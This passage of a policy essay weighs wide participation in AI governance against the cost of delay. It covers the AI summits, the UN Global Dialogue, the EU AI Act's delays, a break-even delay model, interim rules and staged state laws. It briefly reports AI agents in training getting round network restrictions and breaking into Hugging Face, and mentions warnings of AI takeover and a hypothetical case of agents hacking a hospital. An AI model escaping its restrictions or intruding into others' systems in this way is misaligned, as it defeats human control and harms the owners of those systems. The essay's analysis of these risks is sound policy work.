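The activists' influence is clearer in the "parallel track", which they proposed next. Patients who could not join a trial would get a promising drug while the trial continued. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, endorsed the idea in June 1989. The drug ddI reached patients this way that autumn, about two years before the FDA approved it.

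Activists also taught themselves virology and statistics and won places on the committees that planned trials. They could tell researchers that some patients were sharing pills with friends or secretly taking other medicines because the rules for joining a trial were so strict. Activists argued that looser rules would attract patients faster and give them less reason to cheat. Researchers depended on patients' cooperation, so listening to them could save time.

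The case is a limited model for AI because the activists wanted officials to relax a restriction, and they had allies in government and industry who wanted the same. A closer parallel would be patients who campaign for quicker approval of an AI diagnostic tool. People who want new limits on developers would have to overcome industry opposition. Speed also had drawbacks. By 1994 some of the same activists were asking the FDA to require a larger trial of a new AIDS drug before approving it, because they feared that doctors would not learn which treatments worked.

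### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Countries can agree quickly on a non-binding text. Britain announced the first AI summit in June 2023, and 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration there that November. Later summits drew more countries but focused less on catastrophic risk.

| Summit | Countries endorsing the main text | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | The declaration warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI |
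| Seoul, May 2024 | 27, plus the EU (ministers' statement) | Sixteen companies promised to set limits on severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Safety was one topic among many |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 90 | Development and access to AI came first |

Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the warning at Bletchley, so poorer countries were willing to sign a text about catastrophic risk when the host presented one. This table therefore does not prove that wider attendance pushed catastrophe off the agenda.

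French hopes of AI investment and the new American administration's scepticism about AI safety rules probably also contributed to the change in Paris. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not do enough about national security. So a rich country that had been involved from the start was among those objecting that AI's dangers had received too little attention.

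The New Delhi summit is better evidence for the idea that newcomers changed what the summits discussed. India chose the theme of "impact", and its emphasis on development resembled what the Group of 77 later requested at the UN. But the Paris summit, which France chaired and India co-chaired, had already moved in that direction. Each of the four summits had a different host, so the effect of attendance cannot be separated from the effect of the host's priorities.

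### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN has gone furthest in opening AI diplomacy to every country. World leaders called for a global dialogue on AI in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The General Assembly adopted the arrangements by consensus on 26 August 2025, and the first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, more than 21 months after the leaders' call.

The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists delegations from 163 countries at the inaugural Dialogue, while EJIL: Talk! reports nearly 170. Counts of individual participants range from 2,200 in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to 4,200 in EJIL: Talk!. If only the 163 delegations had spoken, sharing two seven-hour days equally, each would have had about five minutes.

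The governments did not negotiate a joint text. Instead, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build up their own abilities.
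- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs investment and cooperation.
- Governments and developers should protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work together.

IISD reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set out four priorities at the meeting: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Only capacity is clearly on the list of points of convergence. The precautionary approach and the bans that civil society coalitions wanted are also missing from it. According to EJIL: Talk!, participants said very little in their statements about where countries might deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

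The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept. The number of countries surely explains part of the difficulty. But the United States had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised global governance of AI, and a smaller meeting that included the Americans would have faced the same objection.

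The Dialogue meets only once a year, for up to two days, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, where the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. Nearly every frontier model now in use will be out of date by then. A universal forum could meet more often, though.

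### What delayed the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act is the best test of how much delay consultation causes, because it is binding, detailed and aimed partly at frontier models. The European Commission consulted the public on its early plans in 2020 and proposed the law in April 2021. The table shows how long each later stage took and where the timetable slipped.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
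| Public consultation on the early plans | February to June 2020 | Under 4 months |
| From proposal to law in force | April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 months |
| Drafting the code of practice | September 2024 to July 2025 | Over 9 months, about 10 weeks past the deadline |
| Postponement of most high-risk duties | August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 months |
| Postponement for AI built into regulated products | August 2027 to August 2028 | 12 months |

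Ordinary lawmaking was the longest stage. National governments took until December 2022 to agree on their position, and the European Parliament took until June 2023. ChatGPT was released in late November 2022, and Parliament added rules for the kind of model behind it, which the Commission's original bill had not specifically covered. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly derailed the final talks by opposing binding rules for such models, partly to protect their own AI companies. Negotiators reached a deal that December.

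The code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the act, involved far more outsiders. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the experts writing it published three drafts for comment. The final version was due on 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. Commission officials said participants had asked for more time to comment, but American companies and the US government were also criticising the code at the time. Developers' legal obligations still began on 2 August 2025, as planned.

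The high-risk duties apply to AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Companies were expected to rely on technical standards to comply, but Europe's standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing them. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed an amendment to delay the duties, citing the missing standards as one reason. The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun.

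The formal consultation in 2020 and the overrun on the code add up to about six months at most. This is probably an overestimate, since officials could work on the law during the consultation and lobbying may explain part of the overrun. The postponement added 12 to 16 months. We can't neatly divide that delay between late standards and industry pressure, because companies used the late standards as their argument for a pause. Consultation may also have lengthened the 39 months of lawmaking, as Rasmussen and Toshkov's results suggest, but we can't tell from a single law how long the same bill would have taken without it.

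The standards were late partly because the experts who write them work by consensus, so one determined objector can delay a text. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, just over half the members of the main AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. Civil society groups held a small share of the seats.

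## How can the gain from inclusion be weighed against the cost of delay?

When the EU postponed the high-risk duties in its AI Act, companies could keep selling AI for hiring and credit decisions without meeting those duties. If the law had kept such systems off the market until the standards were ready, the same delay would have protected people from them. The harm from a delay therefore depends on the interim default, meaning what developers may do while a rule is unfinished.

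### What developers may do in the meantime

In most countries a company can train and release a frontier AI model unless a law forbids it, so a year of talks about a safety rule adds a year of exposure to the danger. By contrast, a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. A year's delay there spares patients possible side effects, but anyone the drug would have helped has to go without it. ACT UP's protesters were fighting delays in drug approval.

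People can exploit the default that applies during consultation, whether it allows a technology or bans it. A company that dislikes a proposed rule gains from every extra round of consultation if it can carry on as before. Opponents of a technology gain from the delay if nobody may use it until the talks end.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, which means AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" for building it, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's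 *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right.

If such a ban held, the public could take as long as it liked to decide without adding to the risk from superintelligence. The second condition would give the public a veto, which is far more power than most consultations offer. But the statement doesn't define strong public buy-in or specify which public must give it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of respondents to the organisers' own poll agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. If governments measured buy-in by polling only Americans, people in Kenya would have no more say than they do now.

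A ban would also postpone whatever good superintelligence might do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. The statement does not cover other AI, so a ban would delay only the benefits that require superintelligence, and nobody knows how large those are.

### The debate on pacing frontier AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

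In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was that, between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got round its network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

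Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, without stopping all training. He proposes that companies first give evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon said they agreed that the pace was a problem. Two months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing was more promising than a pause but that nobody knew what it would mean in practice.

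Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Likewise, extra time for deliberation lowers the risk only if people use it to improve the rules or the technology.

Amodei also says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give it more time for public deliberation. Slower development would make inclusion easier. But his three steps rely on companies, evaluators and governments, and don't give the public or countries without AI companies a role in setting the pace. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a UN process instead, in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards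 for testing and reporting. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

Inclusion could also make a slowdown easier to achieve, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay that Landemore (2026) wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. The essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose keeping to an agreed pace is worth 4 points to each of two companies if both do it, but nothing to a company whose rival races, while racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does. A company should then keep to the pace if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. Landemore and Tang want a citizens'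 assembly, free from company or government control, to set the pace, and independent evaluators to check that everyone keeps to it. They hope this would give rivals enough confidence in one another to cooperate.

This works only if the players would rather pace together than win the race. If racing while a rival paces is worth 5 points, a company will race even when it is certain that the rival will pace. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he meant it, the two governments may also prefer winning to pacing together, and an assembly's assurances would not be enough to make them pace.

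Polls suggest that many Americans would like the default to be stricter. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls. In one by CBS News and YouGov, 55% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. In another, Quinnipiac University asked whether companies should slow down or stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 77% said yes, including 30% who wanted them to stop. The condition about evaluating safety may explain some of the difference, since it gives a reason for the slowdown and makes it sound temporary, but the polls also differed in other ways.

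### Acting too early and acting too late

Even with a permissive default, there can be a good reason to wait. David Collingridge described the dilemma now named after him in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma* (2018) quotes his argument that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time people discover the harm, the technology is often so embedded in the economy and society that it is extremely hard to control.

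That difficulty is partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that, over time, a technology attracts groups that have an interest in keeping it and that obstruct efforts to control it. For example, a hospital that has replaced its receptionists with a chatbot has a reason to oppose a ban on that chatbot.

The dilemma also affects participation. People consulted early have the most power to change a technology but the least experience of it. If officials wait until people have experienced the problems, it may be too late to change the technology. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct later, which in AI would mean adopting rules early but making them easy to revise.

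In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic changed its mind. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought a detailed safety law might miss the real dangers, so it supported laws that made developers disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. He wants independent tests of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, so the default for these models would be restrictive.

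Amodei fears that even the steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in that time. He has a financial interest in AI regulation, but here he is asking for limits on his own company as well as its rivals.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's progress. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to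 withstand and recover from AI's harms.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, some decisions may allow more time for wide participation than Amodei implies. Hospitals and employers adopt AI gradually, so the people it affects can help write the rules as they learn from experience. But some catastrophes don't depend on adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need its staff to change how they worked. Slow adoption therefore gives some protection from gradual harms, but much less from a sudden attack or loss of control.

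According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. A rule aimed at particular abilities could therefore go out of date much sooner, though the finding covers only one company's models and doesn't necessarily mean that harm will arrive twice as fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long their systems take to build and how long people take to check them, which would show directly whether checking is falling behind.

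### How many people should have to agree?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out a general way to weigh participation against the cost of deciding. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person who faces two kinds of cost when choosing how many members of a group must agree before it can act.

External costs are the harm the person expects from decisions that others make without their consent. These costs are highest if any single member can act for the whole group. They fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must, because the person can then refuse anything harmful. Decision costs are the time and effort that agreement takes. They rise as more members have to agree, steeply so near unanimity, where each member can hold out for a better deal. The best rule minimises the sum of the two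 costs.

The right number therefore depends on the decision. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always want unanimous consent if reaching it cost nothing. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they argue that the cost of deciding is the only rational economic reason to settle for less. A decision that could kill millions of people who never agreed to it has enormous external costs, which seems to justify a long and difficult search for agreement.

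That reasoning fits a company that needs the group's consent before training a dangerous model, but not governments that need one another's consent before restricting the company. In the second case, each added veto makes the status quo harder to change, as Tsebelis explained. External costs fall to zero under unanimity only if we ignore the harm that continues while the group fails to act, which may be most of the harm when training is allowed by default.

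The theory also covers only harm to members of the group. All seven members of the G7 might approve a rule that harms people in Kenya, and their unanimity would not reduce that harm. So who belongs to the group and what share of its members must agree are separate choices. A group can widen its membership and still decide by majority, which gives each member less protection than unanimity would but avoids the steepest rise in decision costs.

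### The break-even delay

The break-even delay is the longest delay at which a better but later rule still prevents as much expected harm as an earlier, weaker one. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what this delay depends on.

Suppose that AI poses the same danger every year for H years, after which the rules under discussion no longer matter. A small group can adopt a rule now that removes a share a of the danger. Alternatively, a larger group can adopt a better rule after d years, which removes a share b. Nothing restricts developers while the larger group deliberates. If the expected harm without any rule is h a year, the two rules prevent

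early rule: a × h × H

later rule: b × h × (H − d).

The two amounts are equal when

d = H(b − a)/b.

If the early rule removes 40% of the danger and the later one 50%, the break-even delay is one-fifth of H. That is 2 years if H is 10 years, and 0.6 years (about seven months) if H is 3 years. The next table shows how the break-even delay changes with the quality of the two rules.

| Share removed by early rule | Share removed by later rule | Break-even delay over 10 years | Break-even delay over 3 years |
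|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | None | None |
| 40% | 50% | 2 years | 0.6 years |
| 40% | 80% | 5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10% | 50% | 8 years | 2.4 years |

In the first row, inclusion adds nothing, so any delay makes things worse. A limit on training frontier models might fit this case if the few countries with frontier developers could enforce it alone. A ban on publishing dangerous biological design tools is closer to the last row, because it would achieve little without nearly every country. The same government could therefore have good reason to move fast with a few partners on the training limit and take years to bring everyone into the publication ban.

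The formula also shows roughly which forms of participation are worth the delay. The EU's early consultation on its AI Act and the overrun on its code of practice added about six months at most, just within the 0.6 years that would be justified if they had improved the rules as much as the second row assumes. Vetoes that added two years of bargaining would cancel the whole gain, even over ten years.

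The yearly harm h cancels out of the formula because it multiplies both sides. If AI is ten times as dangerous, choosing the wrong option does ten times as much extra harm, but there is no more reason to prefer the fast one. So "the stakes are too high to wait" is a poor argument by itself. This also holds for a catastrophe that can happen only once, as long as each rule cuts the chance of it by a fixed share at every moment.

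The acceptable delay depends on when the danger occurs. If quick rules would remove 40% of the danger and inclusive rules 50%, waiting for the inclusive rules is worthwhile until one-fifth of the total danger has passed. If the danger is constant over ten years, that takes two years. The table shows how long it takes when the same total danger is spread differently.

| When the danger comes, over 10 years | Break-even delay |
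|---|---|
| The same every year | 2 years |
| Rises steadily from zero | 4.5 years |
| Falls steadily to zero | 1.1 years |
| Half of it in the first year | About 5 months |

Many people expect AI to become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, which by itself would favour waiting for a better rule. But the danger could rise so quickly that most of it arrives soon. Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If about half of the total danger falls in the next year, only a very short consultation is worth the wait. If AI develops twice as fast and the danger passes in half the time, H halves and so does the break-even delay.

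The calculation so far assumes that nothing restrains developers during the wait. If existing rules already remove a share c of the danger, and c is less than a, the break-even delay becomes H(b − a)/(b − c). Over a ten-year period, existing rules that remove 20% of the danger raise the break-even delay from 2 years to about 3.3. If they remove as much danger as the early rule would, no delay is too long on safety grounds.

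### Adopting an early rule and replacing it later

Governments can adopt the quick rule now as an interim default and replace it with the inclusive one when the larger group has finished. The next table compares this option with keeping the quick rule and with waiting for the inclusive one, assuming a one-year delay. The quick rule again removes 40% of the danger and the inclusive rule 50%, except in the third column of results, where both remove 40%. One unit is the harm expected in an average year without any rule, so preventing 4 units means preventing four years' worth of that harm.

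| Option | 10 years | 3 years | 10 years, inclusion adds nothing | 10 years, half the danger in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rule only | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Wait for the inclusive rule | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Early rule, then the inclusive rule | 4.9 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The third option is at least as good as the others in every column, but it assumes that the replacement happens. Once governments have a rule, they may lose interest in improving it, and companies that have adapted to it may resist a change. If p is the chance that the early rule is never replaced, the third option prevents 4.9(1 − p) + 4p units over ten years in the first column. This is more than the 4.5 units from waiting as long as p is below about 44%. In general, the threshold is

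p = ad/[(b − a)(H − d)].

When this exceeds 1, adopting an early rule beats waiting even if nobody ever replaces it. This holds over three years, and also in the final column of the table, because so much of the danger comes early. Getting stuck with the early rule matters more if the inclusive rule is much better. If the inclusive rule removes 80% of the danger over ten years, the threshold falls from 44% to 11%. A negotiator therefore needs to know how often governments revise rules that they call provisional.

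An early rule could also slow the talks on its replacement without stopping them. In the ten-year example, an early rule replaced after four years instead of one would still prevent 4.6 units, slightly more than waiting would. The advantage disappears if the replacement takes five years.

Landemore, who wants ordinary people to have much more power over AI, has proposed something similar. Given several years, she would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global citizens' assembly. But in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she accepts that there may not be time and suggests starting with a worldwide consultation through existing chatbots, which could produce draft principles within months. Online discussions and then citizens' assemblies could improve or replace the draft if time allowed.

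Landemore's first draft would include far more people than a G7 agreement, though she acknowledges that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the chatbots could distort what people say. The draft also would not be legally binding. In the model, principles that no company has to follow might remove almost none of the danger, so governments would probably still need an early, enforceable rule.

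Rosenbacke and colleagues give some historical support for starting small. They examined fifty mechanisms for control and accountability, such as football referees and automatic halts in stock trading, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. However, a list of successful mechanisms will tend to leave out early rules that nobody built on, so we can't tell from it how often small rules grow.

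### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Benefits of AI. A rule that prevents more harm may also keep useful systems from people who need them.
- Failed talks. If there is a one-in-five chance that the larger group never agrees on anything, the later rule in the 40% and 50% example has no advantage left, even with no delay.
- Learning. People may write a better rule in a year's time simply because they know more about AI by then, and inclusion should not get the credit for that.
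- Resentment. Countries shut out of the early rule may be less willing to join its replacement, which would make the replacement weaker.
- Bad additions. Newcomers might weaken a rule, as could happen if they want wider access to dangerous models. In that case the early rule is better even if the later one arrives on the same day.
- Effects on speed. An early rule that slowed frontier development would give the larger group more time.

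Nobody has measured a or b for any AI rule, so people will have to estimate them. Uncertainty about b doesn't prevent a decision. If the inclusive rule is equally likely to remove 40% or 60% of the danger, it has the same expected effect and break-even delay as a rule certain to remove 50%. But advocates of inclusion should be able to explain where the improvement would come from, such as a country whose compliance the rule needs or people with knowledge that its drafters lack.

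The estimates will also vary between decisions involved in the same rule. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept, because that doesn't normally require them to diagnose an urgent technical problem. A company whose AI agents have just broken into a hospital's computers can't wait for an assembly, but an assembly could have decided the year before what would oblige the company to shut the agents down.

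The model also leaves out fairness, because it adds up harm regardless of who suffers it or who agreed to it. Two rules that prevent the same total harm count as equal, even if one protects mainly rich countries and the other protects everyone. People who believe that those affected have a right to a say could require a minimum level of participation and use the model only to compare procedures that meet it. They would then accept some extra risk for the sake of fairness. Part of that risk would fall on the people they want to include, who could reasonably expect to be asked how long they are willing to wait.

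## Which procedures combine early rules with wide participation?

Adopting a rule quickly and improving it later works only if someone revisits it. US regulators have used this approach for decades, so there are figures on how often they revisit their rules.

### Provisional rules with consultation afterwards

In an emergency, or when Congress sets a tight deadline, a US agency can skip the normal consultation and issue an interim final rule, which usually takes effect at once while the public comments on it. The Department of the Interior did this to tighten safety rules for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began in April 2010. Officials still needed almost six months to write the rule, but a suspension of new deepwater drilling reduced the danger for most of that time. The department issued the final version in August 2012.

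In *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how often agencies followed up on rules they had issued without consulting first. The report covers 123 economically important rules of this kind from 2003 to 2010. The table shows what had happened to them by June 2012.

| Outcome | Rules |
|---|---|
| The agency had no discretion over the content | 35 |
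| The agency had discretion but didn't ask for comments | 11 |
| The agency asked for comments but issued no follow-up | 26 |
| The agency issued a follow-up and left the rule unchanged | 20 |
| The agency issued a follow-up and changed the rule | 31 |

Agencies failed to follow up on about a third of the 77 rules on which they had asked for comments. One of these, which defined a "pre-existing condition" under the 2010 health care law, had drawn 4,627 comments. When agencies did follow up, they changed the rule 61% of the time, mostly in response to comments. Some of the neglected rules were less than two years old when the GAO reviewed them, so agencies may have followed up later.

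A one-in-three chance of getting stuck with an early rule would be acceptable in the ten-year example above, where the limit was about 44%. Counting the 20 unchanged rules as stuck too would raise the chance to 60%, above that limit, though some of them may have needed no change.

AI safety rules would probably attract different comments than most of the 123 rules did, since about 70% of those rules involved paying out federal money. Consultation could also weaken a provisional AI rule if most of the comments came from developers. In both of the GAO's examples of changed rules, the changes made compliance cheaper. One was a 2009 rule on screening air cargo, from which the agency dropped two requirements in 2011. An agency that wants comments from people other than developers may have to ask them directly.

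GAO recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to answer comments on such rules. The budget office disagreed, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open. Comments do seem to matter in ordinary rulemaking. In a later GAO survey, *Federal Rulemaking* (2020), almost all of 52 federal offices said comments had led to substantive changes in their final rules, though they were judging their own work.

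An expiry date pushes officials to revisit a rule, but it can also remove protection. In June 2021 the US workplace safety agency issued an emergency standard to protect health workers from Covid-19. The law called for a permanent standard within six months. The agency didn't finish one, and that December it withdrew most of the emergency standard while the Omicron variant was spreading.

An expiry date worked better for the Patriot Act power used to collect phone records in bulk. Congress extended the power several times, then let it lapse on 1 June 2015, and within a day it passed the law that ended bulk collection.

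The government has a reason to negotiate if it would lose a power when a rule lapses, but companies have a reason to stall if they would escape a restriction. A provisional limit on AI developers should therefore stay in force until a replacement is ready. The agency should have a deadline for answering comments, and there should be a right to sue if it misses that deadline.

### Laws that tighten in stages

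California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that begin by requiring disclosure, and Illinois also requires independent audits from a later date. The table shows when the largest developers' main duties start.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Report serious incidents | January 2026, within 15 days | January 2027, within 72 hours | January 2027, within 72 hours |
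| Pay for an independent audit every year | No | No | January 2028 |

The first audits will thus come at least two years after California's first disclosures. MultiState reports in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that campaigners wanted audits in the two earlier laws but could not keep them in. It expects the wait to give people time to develop the necessary expertise. Skadden notes in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it also gives developers time to set up compliance programmes. Both are good reasons to delay the audits, but neither has much to do with including more people.

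Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes how the audits will work. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and not receive a fee that depends on the result. The audit covers whether the developer has a proper framework and follows it. But the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. An honest auditor could therefore approve a developer that sets weak limits and follows them.

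The Illinois law gives the public a small role. Anyone will be able to report a serious incident to the state's emergency management agency, which must recommend changes to the law in a published annual report starting in 2029. People affected by AI could influence those recommendations, though the agency doesn't have to consult them.

The three laws may also affect people far beyond those states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they are in effect a national standard, because frontier developers operate nationwide. A company that makes a model safer to comply with Illinois law will probably sell the same model in Nairobi, where people had no say in the rules.

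No one can yet judge whether the audits reduce risk. The main danger for a staged law is that companies use the wait to lobby against the later stages, as happened when the EU postponed the high-risk duties in its AI Act. Legislators can make this harder by putting the later duties and their dates in the original law, as Illinois did, so the audits can begin without further legislation.

### A treaty now and the details later

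In December 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a treaty on preventing and handling future pandemics. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement about three and a half years later, on 20 May 2025. They got that far by leaving one of the hardest subjects, "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", to a later annex. Under this annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

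The annex is still unfinished, and the agreement can't take effect without it. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that governments have failed to reach consensus since July 2025. They missed their original target of May 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations in September still saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. One of the agreement's architects warned about delay that month in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

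After two more weeks of talks in November, their co-chair, Brazil's ambassador, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The new target is the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if governments meet it, 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

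The ozone negotiators had divided their work differently. They agreed a general convention with almost no firm limits in 1985, then set firm limits in the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Countries could join the convention without waiting for the protocol.

The WHO's members tied the two parts together because poorer countries feared that, once they had promised to share pathogens, rich countries would lose interest in sharing vaccines. Algeria, speaking for the African countries, said in November that neither could come at the expense of the other. The link protects poorer countries' bargaining power but causes delays for everyone.

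An AI treaty could run into the same problem. Its first part might require countries to report dangerous incidents and let inspectors into data centres, while a later protocol promised poorer countries computing power and training. Those countries would then have good reason to block the first part until they got the protocol. Rich countries could reduce that delay by paying for training from the day the first part took effect.

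Governments updated the older International Health Regulations by a faster route. The amendments they adopted in June 2024 took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not objected. Treating silence as consent keeps every country involved without waiting for each parliament to approve. However, a government with few staff may miss the deadline to object, and a powerful one can opt out, as the United States did. If the United States or China opted out of a rule on training frontier models, the rule would achieve little.

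### The UN's scientific panel

A body that already exists can give advice much sooner than one that governments have to set up first. World leaders called for a scientific panel on AI, along with the Global Dialogue, in September 2024, but the UN General Assembly did not appoint the panel's 40 members until February 2026, 17 months later. The members first met on 3 March and presented a preliminary report in Geneva that July. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) says they completed it in three months.

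The members came from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, according to the United Nations. Eight are from African countries, compared with two each from the United States, China and Germany. All members serve in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than two.

The United Nations chose experts from all over the world for its scientific panel on AI, and their report still took catastrophic risk seriously. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warned that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks could have catastrophic results. The panel found that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, but said it couldn't yet draw confident conclusions about how far AI helps people to make chemical or biological weapons. One of the co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua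 Bengio, was already well known for warning about loss of control, which may have influenced the emphasis.

It doesn't seem to have changed any government's decision, though. The warning is missing from the points of convergence that the co-chairs of the UN Global Dialogue listed two months later. The panel can't make rules, and the General Assembly barred it from considering military uses of AI. It also relies on existing research, so it can't discover a danger that companies have kept to themselves.

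The panel has begun issuing briefs on particular topics between its annual reports, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). A brief might help a government that has a few weeks to decide. In an emergency, forty people seeking broad agreement would be too slow, and a few members on call could give a better answer within a day.

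### Citizens' assemblies

The organisers of a citizens' assembly usually write to thousands of randomly selected people, then draw members from those who reply so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Experts and campaigners brief the members, who discuss the subject in small groups and vote on recommendations. The meetings normally take several weekends over a few months, not counting recruitment.

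South Korea offers one of the clearest cases of randomly selected citizens deciding about a technology with catastrophic risks. In July 2017 the government suspended work on two partly built nuclear reactors and gave the public three months to decide whether to finish them. After studying the arguments and attending a three-day meeting, 471 citizens voted, and 59.5% wanted construction to resume. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on stopping construction, but his government accepted the result.

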